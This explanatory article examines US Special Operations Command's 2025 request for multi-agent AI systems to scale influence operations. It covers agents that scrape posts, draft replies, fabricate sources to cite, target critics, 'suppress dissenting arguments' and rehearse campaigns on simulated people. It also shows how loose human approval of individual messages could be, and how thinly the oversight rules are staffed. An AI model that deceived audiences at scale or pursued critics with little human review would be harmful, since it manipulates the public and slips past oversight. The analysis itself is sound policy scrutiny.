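# US Special Operations Command's 2025 request for agentic AI in influence operations

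## What was the document, and did it commit SOCOM to buy anything?

In the summer of 2025 US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) asked industry for AI agents that could take over much of the work of online propaganda aimed at foreign audiences. The request became widely known on 25 August, when The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* quoted from it. According to the article, the document listed many technologies that SOCOM hoped to buy within five to seven years. Most were hardware, such as cameras, sensors and directed energy weapons, but one entry asked for a system of AI agents "with specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". A SOCOM spokesman acknowledged an interest in AI tools and defended it as lawful. The document invited proposals but did not commit SOCOM to buy anything.

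### The command, the mission and the technology

SOCOM, headquartered at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, is the joint command that trains, equips and oversees American special operations forces. It includes the Navy's SEAL teams, the Army's Special Forces and Rangers, and the Marine Raiders. SOCOM's overview of its structure also lists units for military information support operations (MISO).

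MISO is the current name for what the US military long called psychological operations. *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, a 2022 set of SOCOM slides by Shelton Richards, defines them as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences. They aim to influence those audiences' emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately the behavior of foreign governments, groups and individuals. "Influence operation" is a looser term for any organized effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, whether or not the organizer hides its role.

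A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT runs on one. Agentic AI pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and making choices with little human direction. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks candidates for agentic AI experimentation* gives SOCOM's definition, which covers agents that make decisions and carry out complex tasks "without human intervention or with limited human intervention". In a multi-LLM agent system, several language-model agents take different roles and pass work to one another.

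### What a broad agency announcement is

The document was almost certainly part of a broad agency announcement (BAA), a standing public invitation to propose research in listed areas. A BAA comes before any contract binding a buyer and a seller, and before any funded program with a budget, a manager and a formal requirement to meet. Many of the ideas in a BAA never reach the next stage.

In its public notice for the broad agency announcement (BAA), *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2023), SOCOM relied on procurement rules for research "not related to the development of a specific system or hardware procurement". SOCOM could also withhold awards. The review criteria in the announcement's February 2023 text, which The Intercept reproduced in full as *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023), end with the warning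 that "Higher Command priorities may preclude awards under this BAA".

Still, the document is a little more than a wish list. The same public notice cites statutes that let SOCOM pay for prototypes and then for follow-on production, so a successful proposal could legally move from study to fielded product. The 2023 review criteria also give the greatest weight to the chance that work will pass into an acquisition program or a military system. SOCOM told companies which areas it would consider funding, without promising money to any of them.

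### Which document The Intercept read

The Intercept gave no document number, but its description fits Amendment 7 to SOCOM's announcement USSOCOM-BAAST-2020. That identification is an inference, and some parts of it are more certain than others.

Strong evidence links the document to the announcement. The Intercept said the document came from SOCOM's acquisition arm, Special Operations Forces Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, which also runs the announcement. The document's horizon of five to seven years matches the wording of the public notice. The Intercept also wrote that the list still included a request for deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that pass for real recordings), a request it had first reported in 2023. That request came from Amendment 3 to the same announcement.

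None of this identifies a particular amendment, because the phrase about five to seven years was already there in 2023. The evidence for which amendment it was is mostly timing. SOCOM posted Amendment 7 on 28 July 2025, effective 1 August, and told interested parties that it contained "extensive changes", according to the updated notice, *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025). The Intercept's story followed four weeks later. In the week of the posting, DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* reported a new subsection on autonomy and AI that asked for agentic AI by name. Sandboxx's *SOCOM has now included AI in its top-tech wish list* gave the updated list's length as 43 pages.

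Both articles, however, concern AI for drones and robots, and neither mentions MISO. They show that SOCOM was adding agentic AI to the list in July 2025, but not that it added the passage on propaganda at the same time. SOCOM had also revised its areas of interest in Amendment 6, in October 2024, so the passage could be some months older than the news about it. Comparing The Intercept's quotations with the text of Amendment 7 would settle the question.

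If the identification is right, the document was public and unclassified, although some people who reposted The Intercept's story called it classified or leaked. SOCOM's contracting officers upload the amendments to SAM.gov, the US government's public site for contract notices, and two defense news outlets quoted the new one weeks before The Intercept's story. Every page of the 2023 text is marked "unclassified". The Intercept wrote only that it had reviewed the document. The 2023 instructions do include a separate address for classified submissions, and a company's proposal for an influence system might well go there.

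SOCOM's papers also give different closing dates for the announcement. The body of the notice gives 31 December 2025. A copy on HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts, lists a response deadline of 29 October 2029. Slides that the command showed to industry in May 2025 give December 2030. SOCOM probably extended the announcement without updating the old date in the body, since Amendment 6 changed the section on the closing date. The invitation remained open after 2025, since Strahan's *Science & Technology Overview*, a SOCOM presentation from May 2026, still listed it among the ways to work with the command.

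### From deepfakes to agents

SOCOM had been asking for propaganda technology under this announcement for years. The February 2023 text contains an entry on military information support operations (MISO), but SOCOM's list of changes for that amendment covers only the closing date and the submission instructions. The entry must therefore have been in place by Amendment 2, of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

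In that entry, SOCOM sought technology for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". The entry was in a chapter on "effects", alongside directed energy and offensive cyber weapons, and contained three requests. SOCOM wanted a tool to gather data from social media and local media so that its people could craft messages. It also wanted a next generation of deepfakes, or something similar, to deliver messages through "non-traditional channels". Finally, it wanted a way to take over internet-connected devices, including household ones, and use them to collect information from local populations and learn which messages those populations might accept.

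The Intercept published the text in March 2023. SOCOM made "numerous revisions" to its areas of interest that November and revised them again in October 2024 and July 2025. At some point in that period, the MISO entry acquired a new heading, "Advanced Technology Augmentations to Military Information Support Operations", and a new focus.

The 2025 request changed the division of labor between software and personnel. In the 2022 wording, software collects material and fabricates media, while MISO personnel "craft and direct" the operation. The agents in the 2025 request would do much of the crafting, replying to posts and rehearsing campaigns on simulated audiences. Scale also became an explicit aim. The request for deepfakes and the idea of harvesting online data to shape messages both carried over. The phrase "disinformation campaigns" does not appear in the passages that The Intercept quoted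 in 2025, but those are extracts, so its absence is not evidence that SOCOM removed it.

### How a proposal would become an award

In May 2025, Howard Strahan, then deputy director of SOCOM's science and technology directorate, described the selection process for industry in *Science & Technology Deep Dive*. He said a company begins by submitting a quad chart, a one-page summary in four boxes. Under the 2023 instructions, the boxes cover the technology and its use to special operations forces, the team, the cost by year, and the schedule.

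The official in charge of the relevant field then decides whether the idea is "disruptive" or "incremental". SOCOM's component commands evaluate and rank disruptive ideas, while the offices that manage existing equipment compare incremental ones with their upgrade plans. In 2023 the MISO entry was on the disruptive list, so a proposal for propaganda agents would probably go to the component commands, which might one day use the agents.

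If the summary passes the first review, SOCOM asks for a white paper, which may run to five pages under the 2023 rules. Reviewers evaluate the paper and rank it against the others. Each of the two reviews takes 30 days. SOCOM chooses whom to fund only after the second review, and under the 2023 rules it must first request a full proposal. Companies that fail either review get an email with advice on other ways to approach the command.

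According to Strahan's slides, SOCOM updates the announcement in the third quarter of each year for selections in the following fiscal year. In the 2026 edition of *Science & Technology Deep Dive*, Strahan added that submissions close on 5 January. If the command kept to that schedule, companies answering Amendment 7 had until January 2026, and the first awards are very unlikely to have come before that spring.

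### How much money there was

The sums are small by military standards. In Strahan's 2025 slides, MISO is one of five focus areas in a portfolio called Scalable Precision Effects, along with electromagnetic warfare, directed energy, kinetic effects and offensive cyber. The whole portfolio had about $12 million a year for research and development, the smallest amount among the directorate's five portfolios.

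Strahan gave no figure for MISO alone, but an even split would give it $2.4 million a year. Under the 2023 rules, projects were to cost between $3 million and $15 million in total and last two to five years. A project in the middle of both ranges, at $9 million over three and a half years, would cost about $2.6 million a year, more than MISO's even share. Money on this scale could pay for a prototype but not a worldwide propaganda service. If a prototype worked, another office would have to find the budget to field it.

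A year later the portfolio had $14 million, and MISO was no longer among its focus areas, which Strahan's 2026 slides list as offensive cyber, electromagnetic warfare, kinetic attack and non-kinetic attack. SOCOM had not necessarily dropped the subject. Propaganda fits under "non-kinetic", the directorate was merging its portfolios because it was losing staff, and an undated list of interests on SOCOM's website still includes MISO technology.

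### What SOCOM did next

SOCOM later pursued agentic AI publicly, but for other purposes. In December 2025 it issued a request for information, under a separate number, inviting companies to demonstrate agents at an experiment planned for April 2026 at Avon Park Air Force Range in Florida (SOCOM, 2025). Replies were due by 12 January. DefenseScoop's list of intended uses included software development, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and mission planning, but not influence operations. The event was for companies to show their tools and get feedback from special operations troops, not for SOCOM to buy anything.

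In October 2026, *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (Brandi Vincent, 2026) reported an agreement worth up to $7.5 million between SOCOM and Smack Technologies, a Texas startup that former Marine special operators helped to found. Its product, Omega, generates and repairs plans for military campaigns, not messaging campaigns. It relies mainly on small specialized models and uses large language models only in a narrow role. Vincent does not connect the deal to the MISO entry. SOCOM buys AI for many reasons and through many channels, so this deal is not evidence that the 2025 request led to a purchase.

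No award for the propaganda agents in the MISO entry is publicly known, but SOCOM may still have made one. The copy of the notice on HigherGov shows none, but it dates from July 2025, before companies could have answered Amendment 7. An award would also normally have its own contract number, so it might not appear in the notice. A classified project might leave no public trace at all.

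## What did SOCOM want the software to do?

The public description of the software consists of a few sentences that The Intercept quoted. SOCOM asked for a system that would read what foreign audiences write online, reply to them, and provide material to cite in its replies. The system would also study people who objected and rehearse campaigns on simulated audiences.

SOCOM said it wanted the software because the online world "moves too fast" for military personnel to keep up with. A purpose-built program, it wrote, would let the command "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". An article in Small Wars Journal, a publication on irregular warfare, contains a similar complaint: stories become accepted as fact within minutes, while the Pentagon takes weeks to reach a decision. These may be two different problems. Software that writes will help if writing is the slow part,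 but if approval is, faster drafting will only lengthen the approving officer's queue unless the command lets some messages go out without individual approval. The quoted passages don't show which delay SOCOM had in mind.

### A staff of agents

A developer creates the "specialized roles" SOCOM asked for by giving several copies of a language model separate instructions, tools and stored notes, and adding a program to coordinate them. One copy might sort incoming posts while another drafts replies and a third checks the drafts against a list of rules. Each copy then has a short task and only the material it needs. The checker can catch the drafter's mistakes, although copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors. An operator can follow fifty debates instead of five by starting more copies, whereas a human unit would have to find more linguists.

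SOCOM wanted agents that reproduce the "specific knowledge, skills, abilities, personality traits, and sociocultural attributes" of people on a team. Each agent would simulate a colleague, perhaps a regional specialist or a skeptical editor. SOCOM also wanted the system to "brainstorm" campaigns, which may explain the interest in personality, because identical agents would rarely disagree.

The closest concept in the research literature is the "swarm" defined in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, and adapt to reactions as they come in. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Like a swarm, the software SOCOM wanted would divide up the work and respond in real time. However, the quoted sentences contain nothing about lasting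 false identities or how many accounts the agents would use, and SOCOM did not specify whose accounts would post the replies.

### Reading, replying and supplying the sources

The system's basic cycle was to "scrape the information environment, analyze the situation and respond with messages" that serve MISO objectives. Scraping is the automated copying of online content. Analysis would identify, from thousands of posts, which topics are spreading, who is promoting them and what each writer thinks. Language models suit this work because one model can sort posts in many languages. The software's errors in analysis carry into its messages, so if it mistakes a supporter's sarcasm for hostility, it will respond to that person as an opponent.

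SOCOM also wanted the software to write material that friendly messages could cite. This could be a fact sheet with the US government's name on it, or an article on a website that looks independent. A reader who checked a citation to such an article would land on another page from the same operation. Other software might read the page too. Schroeder and colleagues point to the "Pravda" network, a set of pro-Kremlin sites with so few human visitors that its main audience seems to be the programs that gather training data for language models. Anything SOCOM's agents put on the open web could enter chatbots the same way, even if nobody intended it.

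SOCOM also wanted information about "individuals or groups that are attempting to counter or discredit our messages", so that the software could write text aimed at each of them. The quoted wording covers both a hostile government's propaganda office and a local fact-checker who has found a real error, without distinguishing between them.

### One post, followed through the system

Suppose the United States is helping to enlarge a port in a small coastal country, and a MISO unit has to maintain local support. The planners try several themes on simulated townspeople and choose jobs, which does best. Then a fish seller writes online that the new port will close the market where she trades.

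A collecting agent picks up her post because it mentions the port and is spreading. An analyzing agent classifies it as a worry about livelihoods. A drafting agent writes a reply in the local language saying that the market will move rather than close, and another agent creates a page about the move for the reply to cite. After the reply goes out, a local journalist answers that the port authority has announced no such move and asks who wrote the page. The journalist now counts as someone trying to discredit the message, so the system gathers what it can about her and drafts a message meant only for her.

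A person could step in at almost any point. An officer could approve the theme, read each draft before it goes out, or decide whether a journalist is a proper target. Somebody could also call the port authority to check that the relocation plan exists, since a language model can write a convincing page about it either way. Under a looser arrangement, the officer would approve a theme and leave the wording to the agents. Under the loosest, the officer would watch a log and could halt the system, but only after the fish seller had received her reply. SOCOM's spokesman spoke of human oversight in general terms, but the quoted text does not specify where a person must approve a message or be able to stop one. A command that wants to influence audiences "in real time" would have reason to prefer the looser arrangements.

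### What "suppress" could mean

The phrase "suppress dissenting arguments" drew more attention than any other in the request, and The Intercept put it in its headline. SOCOM may have meant only that the software should out-argue dissenters. In that case, the fish seller's post would stay up with a reply beneath it, and readers could compare the two. "Suppress" would be too strong a word for rebuttal, and the main worry would be whether readers know who is replying.

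SOCOM may instead have meant drowning dissenters out with so many friendly posts that few people see the dissent, and those who do take it for a fringe view. Schroeder and colleagues describe how cheap machine-written text overwhelms people's feeds and how many seemingly independent voices create a false impression of agreement. Such an operation would almost certainly need many accounts that hide their common owner, since a hundred posts from one labeled military account would not look like a local consensus.

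The harshest possibility is that operators could try to get a post removed through false complaints to the platform, or disrupt the channel that carries it. That would be censorship in the ordinary sense, because nobody could read the argument any longer. SOCOM's 2022 wording listed "communication disruption" beside influence operations, so the idea would predate this entry.

The sentence only weakly indicates what "suppress" means. The word appears between replying to posts and producing source material, which are both kinds of writing, and its object is "arguments" rather than accounts or people, so removal seems less likely. But SOCOM listed suppression separately from replying, so it presumably wanted more than a reply alone could achieve. Drowning out the arguments is perhaps the most natural reading, though the quotations do not settle the matter. Schroeder and colleagues warn that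 a government could suppress dissent even with defensive agents that label every message they post.

### What "access" could mean

SOCOM wanted the program to "access profiles, networks, and systems" belonging to its critics. Profiles are often public, and "networks" can mean who follows whom. If the software only read public pages, it would be doing what journalists and advertisers already do, but on a larger scale and for a different purpose.

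"Systems" is harder to read that way. A person's or group's system is most naturally a computer or a mail server, and few people leave those open to the public. Taken literally, SOCOM's request was for software that would break into critics' accounts or machines as well as write text. The request could also cover methods short of hacking, such as buying personal data from brokers, or befriending a critic from a false account to read posts meant for friends.

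SOCOM's earlier request for a way to take over household devices gives the intrusive reading some support. But the 2025 passage is loosely written, with "military remembers" where the writer surely meant "members", so a single noun in it is weak evidence for a large conclusion. The journalist in the example would be much worse off if the software broke in, because it would expose her sources and private messages even if no tailored message ever reached her. If it read only public pages, she would get replies from an unusually well-informed stranger.

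### Rehearsing on simulated people

SOCOM also wanted to "test operational campaigns against agent-based replicas of individuals and groups". To simulate a person with a language model, a researcher puts a description of that person in the prompt and asks the model to answer a question as they would. The description can be a line of demographic facts or the transcript of a long interview. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a simulated opinion poll, a method researchers call silicon sampling. The model gives the answer that its training makes likely for someone of that description, so the result depends on how much the description contains and how much text by and about similar people was in the training data.

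Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging early results from using AI to simulate individual people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and the same people completed surveys and behavioral experiments. The researchers then gave a model each person's transcript and compared its answers with that person's own. The replicas matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again, according to *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

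That 85% is a ratio, and the raw scores are lower. In the November 2026 revision of the study, replicas built from interviews matched participants' answers on 69.4% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. Replicas built from demographic facts alone reached 60.4%, so the two-hour interviews added nine percentage points. The interviews did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games with money at stake.

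Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built replicas of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and their replicas in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. One outcome was whether someone would share a particular article on social media. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detailed replicas scored 0.748, replicas built from demographics scored 0.746 and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between replicas and their originals averaged about 0.20, so the replicas were poor at predicting which people would respond more strongly than others, which anyone tailoring messages to individuals needs to know. They were not much better at predicting averages. The researchers estimated that the replicas' mean answer was about as accurate as the mean of a sample of ten real people.

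Both studies used Americans, whom English-language training data covers unusually well, but SOCOM's audiences live elsewhere. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on survey questions from 59 countries and found lower accuracy for places such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq than for North America, Europe and Australia. More than 95% of Iraqis in the real survey trusted their families completely, against about 60% of Americans, yet one model put the share near 40% for both. Another model, prompted in English to choose between freedom and security as a Jordanian, put all its weight on freedom, though 90% of Jordanians in the survey chose security. Prompting in Arabic raised the weight on security to 79%. Giving the models a group's real answers to related questions also helped in most cases, but this requires that the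 group has already been surveyed.

Those models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones do well where data is plentiful. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of differences between groups right 79 to 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

It is less clear that such progress will reach poorly documented populations. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) compares models' general ability with their skill at simulating opinion in different places. General ability explained 60% of the variation in that skill for Canada, but 6% for Pakistan and 8% for Myanmar. The link was stronger for places that appeared more often in a sample of training text. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee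 and colleagues used four leading models to predict the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries and found a similar divide.

A model can match a country's average survey answers without representing the individuals who live there. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small open models on survey data from 30 European countries. Most of the improvement came from naming the country in the prompt, and adding more detail about the respondent brought no consistent gain. Averaging the real survey results of neighboring countries came closer to a country's true level than any version of the models.

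To rehearse a campaign, a planner also needs to know how a message would change opinion, not just what people currently think. Wang cites an encouraging result from Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of 70 American survey experiments. But Park and colleagues found exaggerated experimental effects among the distortions in simulated people, and using interviews and surveys together removed only about half of the typical distortion. A campaign could therefore look strong in rehearsal only because the simulation exaggerated its effects.

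The people Park's team replicated had volunteered for two hours of questions, and Stanford HAI reports that the team restricts access to the replicas and keeps a log so that participants can see how theirs are used. A foreign critic would not give SOCOM such an interview, so the command would have to build the replica from whatever it could collect. The more lifelike it wanted the replica to be, the more tempted it would be to interpret "access" in the intrusive sense.

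### Models of whole societies

SOCOM's largest request was for "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could try out scenarios. Members of a simulated society react to one another, unlike respondents in a simulated poll. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), each agent sees a feed of 40 posts in each of 20 rounds and chooses whether to like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers change the feed and compare the effect with a field experiment on real people. Few projects make such a comparison. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis" in which many studies only ask human judges whether the output seems plausible. That test is weak for a MISO unit because its planners may know the target society mainly from outside.

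Simulation size is no longer the main obstacle. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports a 15-step run with 19,235 agents, which took about 275,000 language model calls. The agents are synthetic people, weighted to match known population totals. The researchers caution that claims about real-world cause and effect need outside checks.

Other military research offices have acknowledged the limits of current methods. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military Researchers asking industry to capitalize on machine learning* reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sought new ways to predict collective behavior because progress had stalled. The Office of Naval Research's *Analytics, Modeling and Simulation for Local and Regional Situation Awareness* describes many of the places where US missions occur as data "deserts". A simulation of society in such a place would be based on little real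 data, and planners would have few surveys to check it against.

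## How did officials defend the request, and what rules apply?

SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard defended the request in a statement to The Intercept. He said the Defense Department's Responsible AI framework covers all of the command's AI and requires "human oversight and decision-making". He also said SOCOM's online MISO complies with US law and policy, and that its operations "do not target the American public". The Intercept quoted nothing from him about suppressing arguments or gaining access to critics' systems.

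The claim about Americans has the firmest legal backing, because Congress has restricted military propaganda at home. Congress permits a good deal of it abroad, including secret campaigns. The claim about human oversight has the weakest backing, because Congress has left human control of the software largely to department policy, which changed less than five months after Lessard's statement.

### The ban on propaganda at home

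Section 2241a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, dates from 2009. It bars the department from spending money on publicity or propaganda "within the United States" unless another law specifically authorizes it. It does not define propaganda or restrict messages for people abroad. A similar ban covers the whole government. Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026) traces that ban to 1951 and quotes the fiscal 2026 version, which extends to spending "by private contractor". SOCOM therefore could not avoid that ban by hiring a company to run propaganda agents.

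In December 2022 Congress added a ban written for MISO. Section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code denies funds to any clandestine operation "designed to influence" American politics or policies, the opinions of US persons, or media that US organizations produce for them. The ban depends on an operation's purpose, so it should protect Americans abroad as well as those at home. But because it covers only operations "designed" to influence Americans, an operation that planners honestly aim at Jordanians does not break it merely because some Americans read and believe the posts.

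The Department of Defense directive *Information Operations (IO)* (2013, amended 2017) also prohibits activities, whether open or secret, that are "directed at or intended to manipulate" audiences or opinions in the United States.

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which often comes up in this debate, mainly concerns agencies other than the military. Its basic grant of authority, the U.S. Code's *General authorization*, names the Secretary of State and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, which oversaw US-funded broadcasting abroad. The limits on the military come from the defense statutes and the spending ban.

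### How foreign messages reach Americans

Lessard said the operations do not "target" Americans, which is a narrower claim than saying Americans will not see them. The Intercept noted that material spreads easily across the internet, so it is hard to guarantee that foreign and American audiences stay separate. In the port example, the fish seller may have a cousin in New Jersey who shares the military's reply, or an American reporter may quote the web page that the agents wrote to support it.

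In Section 397, Congress told the Pentagon's chief adviser on information operations to run a "rigorous risk management process" for US persons' exposure to material meant only for foreigners. The adviser has to mitigate the risk of exposure but does not have to prevent it entirely. In *Mechanized Propaganda*, Brad N. (2026) argues that tools for foreign influence inevitably affect domestic debate because both use the same platforms, and calls for explicit firewalls. Such an effect may not be inevitable for a small campaign in a language few people speak, but it plausibly is for a large one in English or Spanish.

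Automation also makes it harder to avoid targeting Americans. Suppose a researcher in Chicago discovers who made the page about the fish market and says so online. SOCOM's wording on people who try to discredit its messages contains no exception for Americans. If the agents then wrote to her from a disguised account to change her mind, they would violate Section 398. To avoid that, the software would have to work out that she is American, from a username and a few posts, before contacting her. Having an officer check every individual target would be safer but slower.

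### What the law permits abroad

The main provision on influencing foreign audiences is Section 1631 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. In it, Congress affirmed that the Secretary of Defense may conduct operations in the information environment, "including clandestine operations", to defend the United States, its allies and its interests. Congress defined a clandestine operation as one whose sponsors intend that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The authority extends to influence operations outside war zones, and "interests" is a broad word, so a secret campaign in favor of a port in a peaceful country could be lawful. The military would still need approval for each campaign, because the section does not authorize any particular one.

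Section 1631 also determined which oversight rules apply. A covert action, in which the US government hides its role in influencing events abroad, ordinarily requires a written finding by the president and a report to the congressional intelligence committees. The law exempts "traditional military activities", and lawyers could have disputed whether secret propaganda in peacetime was one. Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, explains that Congress settled the question by declaring that it is. The covert-action rules therefore did not apply to the military's campaigns, and Congress instead required quarterly briefings for its defense committees. Chesney, a law professor, thought it was "probably a mistake" not to require the 48-hour notice that already applied to sensitive cyber operations.

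Congress partly corrected this in 2022. Under Section 398, the secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a command carries out a new MISO plan or changes the scope of an old one. The notice must cover the audience, tactics, personnel, cost and desired outcome. The secretary must also report each year on all the plans the department carried out.

None of these provisions requires a message to foreigners to be true or to carry the US government's name. Section 397 leaves standards for "public acknowledgment, if any" to the information operations adviser. The department's 2016 instruction on MISO may contain stricter rules, but the Pentagon's website gives only its title and marks it as a controlled document. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check Lessard's claim that SOCOM follows policy.

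That instruction was due for revision. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to go back to calling MISO psychological operations, or PSYOP. His memo, the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), calls for full implementation by the end of September 2026. (Department of War is the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department.) The name change does not loosen the law, since Hegseth kept the definition limited to foreign audiences and treated PSYOP as interchangeable with MISO in existing statutes.

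If SOCOM's software broke into critics' computers, Congress's separate rules for military cyber operations would probably also apply. Approval of a propaganda plan would not settle whether the break-in was lawful.

### Who approves a campaign

Several officials would learn of the port campaign. Under the 2013 directive, the under secretary for policy reviews and approves every MISO program that a combatant command, such as SOCOM, runs in peacetime. The U.S. Code's *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment* bars the secretary from authorizing an operation meant to have an effect in a country without fully informing the US ambassador there. The defense committees would receive notice within two days of the campaign's start.

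But all these people deal with programs and plans, so none of them would have to see the reply to the fish seller. A plan for agents to post ten thousand replies a day produces one notice to Congress, just as a plan to drop leaflets does. If a unit replaced its human writers with agents halfway through a campaign, lawyers might disagree about whether that was a "change in scope". The committees would have a good argument that they should be told about the change, because a notice has to describe tactics and personnel.

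### The Responsible AI framework

Any rule about individual messages would have to come from elsewhere, and Lessard pointed to the Responsible AI framework. In August 2025 the framework was based on five ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 and a 2022 strategy for applying them. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Personnel must use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what an AI system does, experts must be able to audit how it works, and someone must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

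The principles do not require a person to approve every output. Even the loosest arrangement for the port campaign, in which an officer watches a log, might well satisfy all five. Lessard was therefore broadly accurate, but did not promise that anyone would read a message before it went out.

The department also had few people to enforce the principles. As of February 2026, the office that oversees them had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The figure comes from an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.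 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, lists agentic AI among the uses the auditors examined.

By then Hegseth had redefined "responsible AI". The strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January has a section on responsible AI whose title, as Defense One (2026) quotes it, includes the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a speech three days later, Hegseth said that responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. That definition does not include human oversight, which was central to Lessard's assurance.

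The strategy uses "truthful" to describe the answers a model gives its user, and objects to "ideological 'tuning'" that would distort them. A model could meet that standard by telling a MISO officer the truth about the port, and still write a false post about it on the officer's instructions.

The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", Defense One reports. Under such a contract, a supplier that normally forbids covert influence campaigns could not hold the military to that ban. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board cannot waive the spending bans or the notices to Congress. It could presumably waive the ethical principles, which are only policy, although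 no such waiver for MISO software is publicly known.

Hegseth did not formally abolish the framework. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's approach to safe and trustworthy systems, and recommended that the department's chief AI office address the staff shortage. The following month the administration rebranded that office as the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts then urged the renamed office to publish as much as its predecessor had. Anyone relying on Lessard's assurance in late 2026 would want to know which version of the framework SOCOM applies.

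### The case for propaganda agents

Commanders were asking for such tools well before ChatGPT. General Richard Clarke, who then led SOCOM, told an industry conference in 2020 that the command would need AI "specifically for information operations". The Cipher Brief reports that commanders Clarke had met in Afghanistan were spending 60 percent of their time on the information side of the war, trying to influence the Taliban and the Afghan public. SOCOM had long exerted influence by stationing small teams in dozens of countries. Clarke thought online work could now have more effect if the command could learn how adversaries and populations were thinking.

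This is a reasonable military argument, because persuasion can sometimes spare people from force, and a unit that cannot read what a population is writing will persuade badly. But Clarke emphasized understanding an audience and making messages resonate. The 2025 request went further, since its agents would also write the replies.

William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the Pentagon, told The Intercept that China and Russia already run large-scale influence campaigns with AI, and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". If a rival can publish a thousand versions of a false story in an afternoon, linguists answering one post at a time will lose most of the audience before they finish. On this view, refusing to use AI leaves foreign audiences to those who use it.

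In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Yayboke describes how agents could carry out influence operations. He argues that who receives a message, and when, matters as much as what it contains. One group of agents would find the important websites and accounts in a target country, and people would check the list. Other agents would collect, filter and analyze what appears there, then suggest when and where to post. They could also write the content.

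Yayboke's conditions are that the United States never use these tools at home, that the content never encourage or excuse harm to civilians, and that humans have control at several points. He also writes that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets. His conditions would make SOCOM's system safer, but they do not include telling an audience who is speaking. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he has a professional interest in AI.

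Special operations leaders made the threat sound more urgent in 2026. Tucker (2026) reports one warning in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the article, *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, SOCOM's commander, said that pranksters had used AI even on his own staff and was concerned that hostile agents might quietly alter data in American intelligence systems. InternetUA lists Russia, China and Burkina Faso's military government among the users of AI for disinformation and control.

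Bradley's warning is a better argument for verification than for propaganda. Officers who cannot tell whether a voice or document is real need ways to authenticate it, and more synthetic text from their own side would not help them. If SOCOM's AI agents published convincing articles under invented names, American analysts might mistake some for genuine local opinion.

### GoLaxy and the argument from rivals' use

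The most specific evidence about a rival concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. The Intercept cites two New York Times pieces about it. In an essay, Brett Benson, a political scientist, and Brett Goldstein, a former defense official, wrote that GoLaxy can scan public social media and produce tailored propaganda. In a news article, Julian Barnes reported that the company can quickly write posts that counter opposing arguments, has run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and has gathered data on members of Congress. He also reported that GoLaxy privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government.

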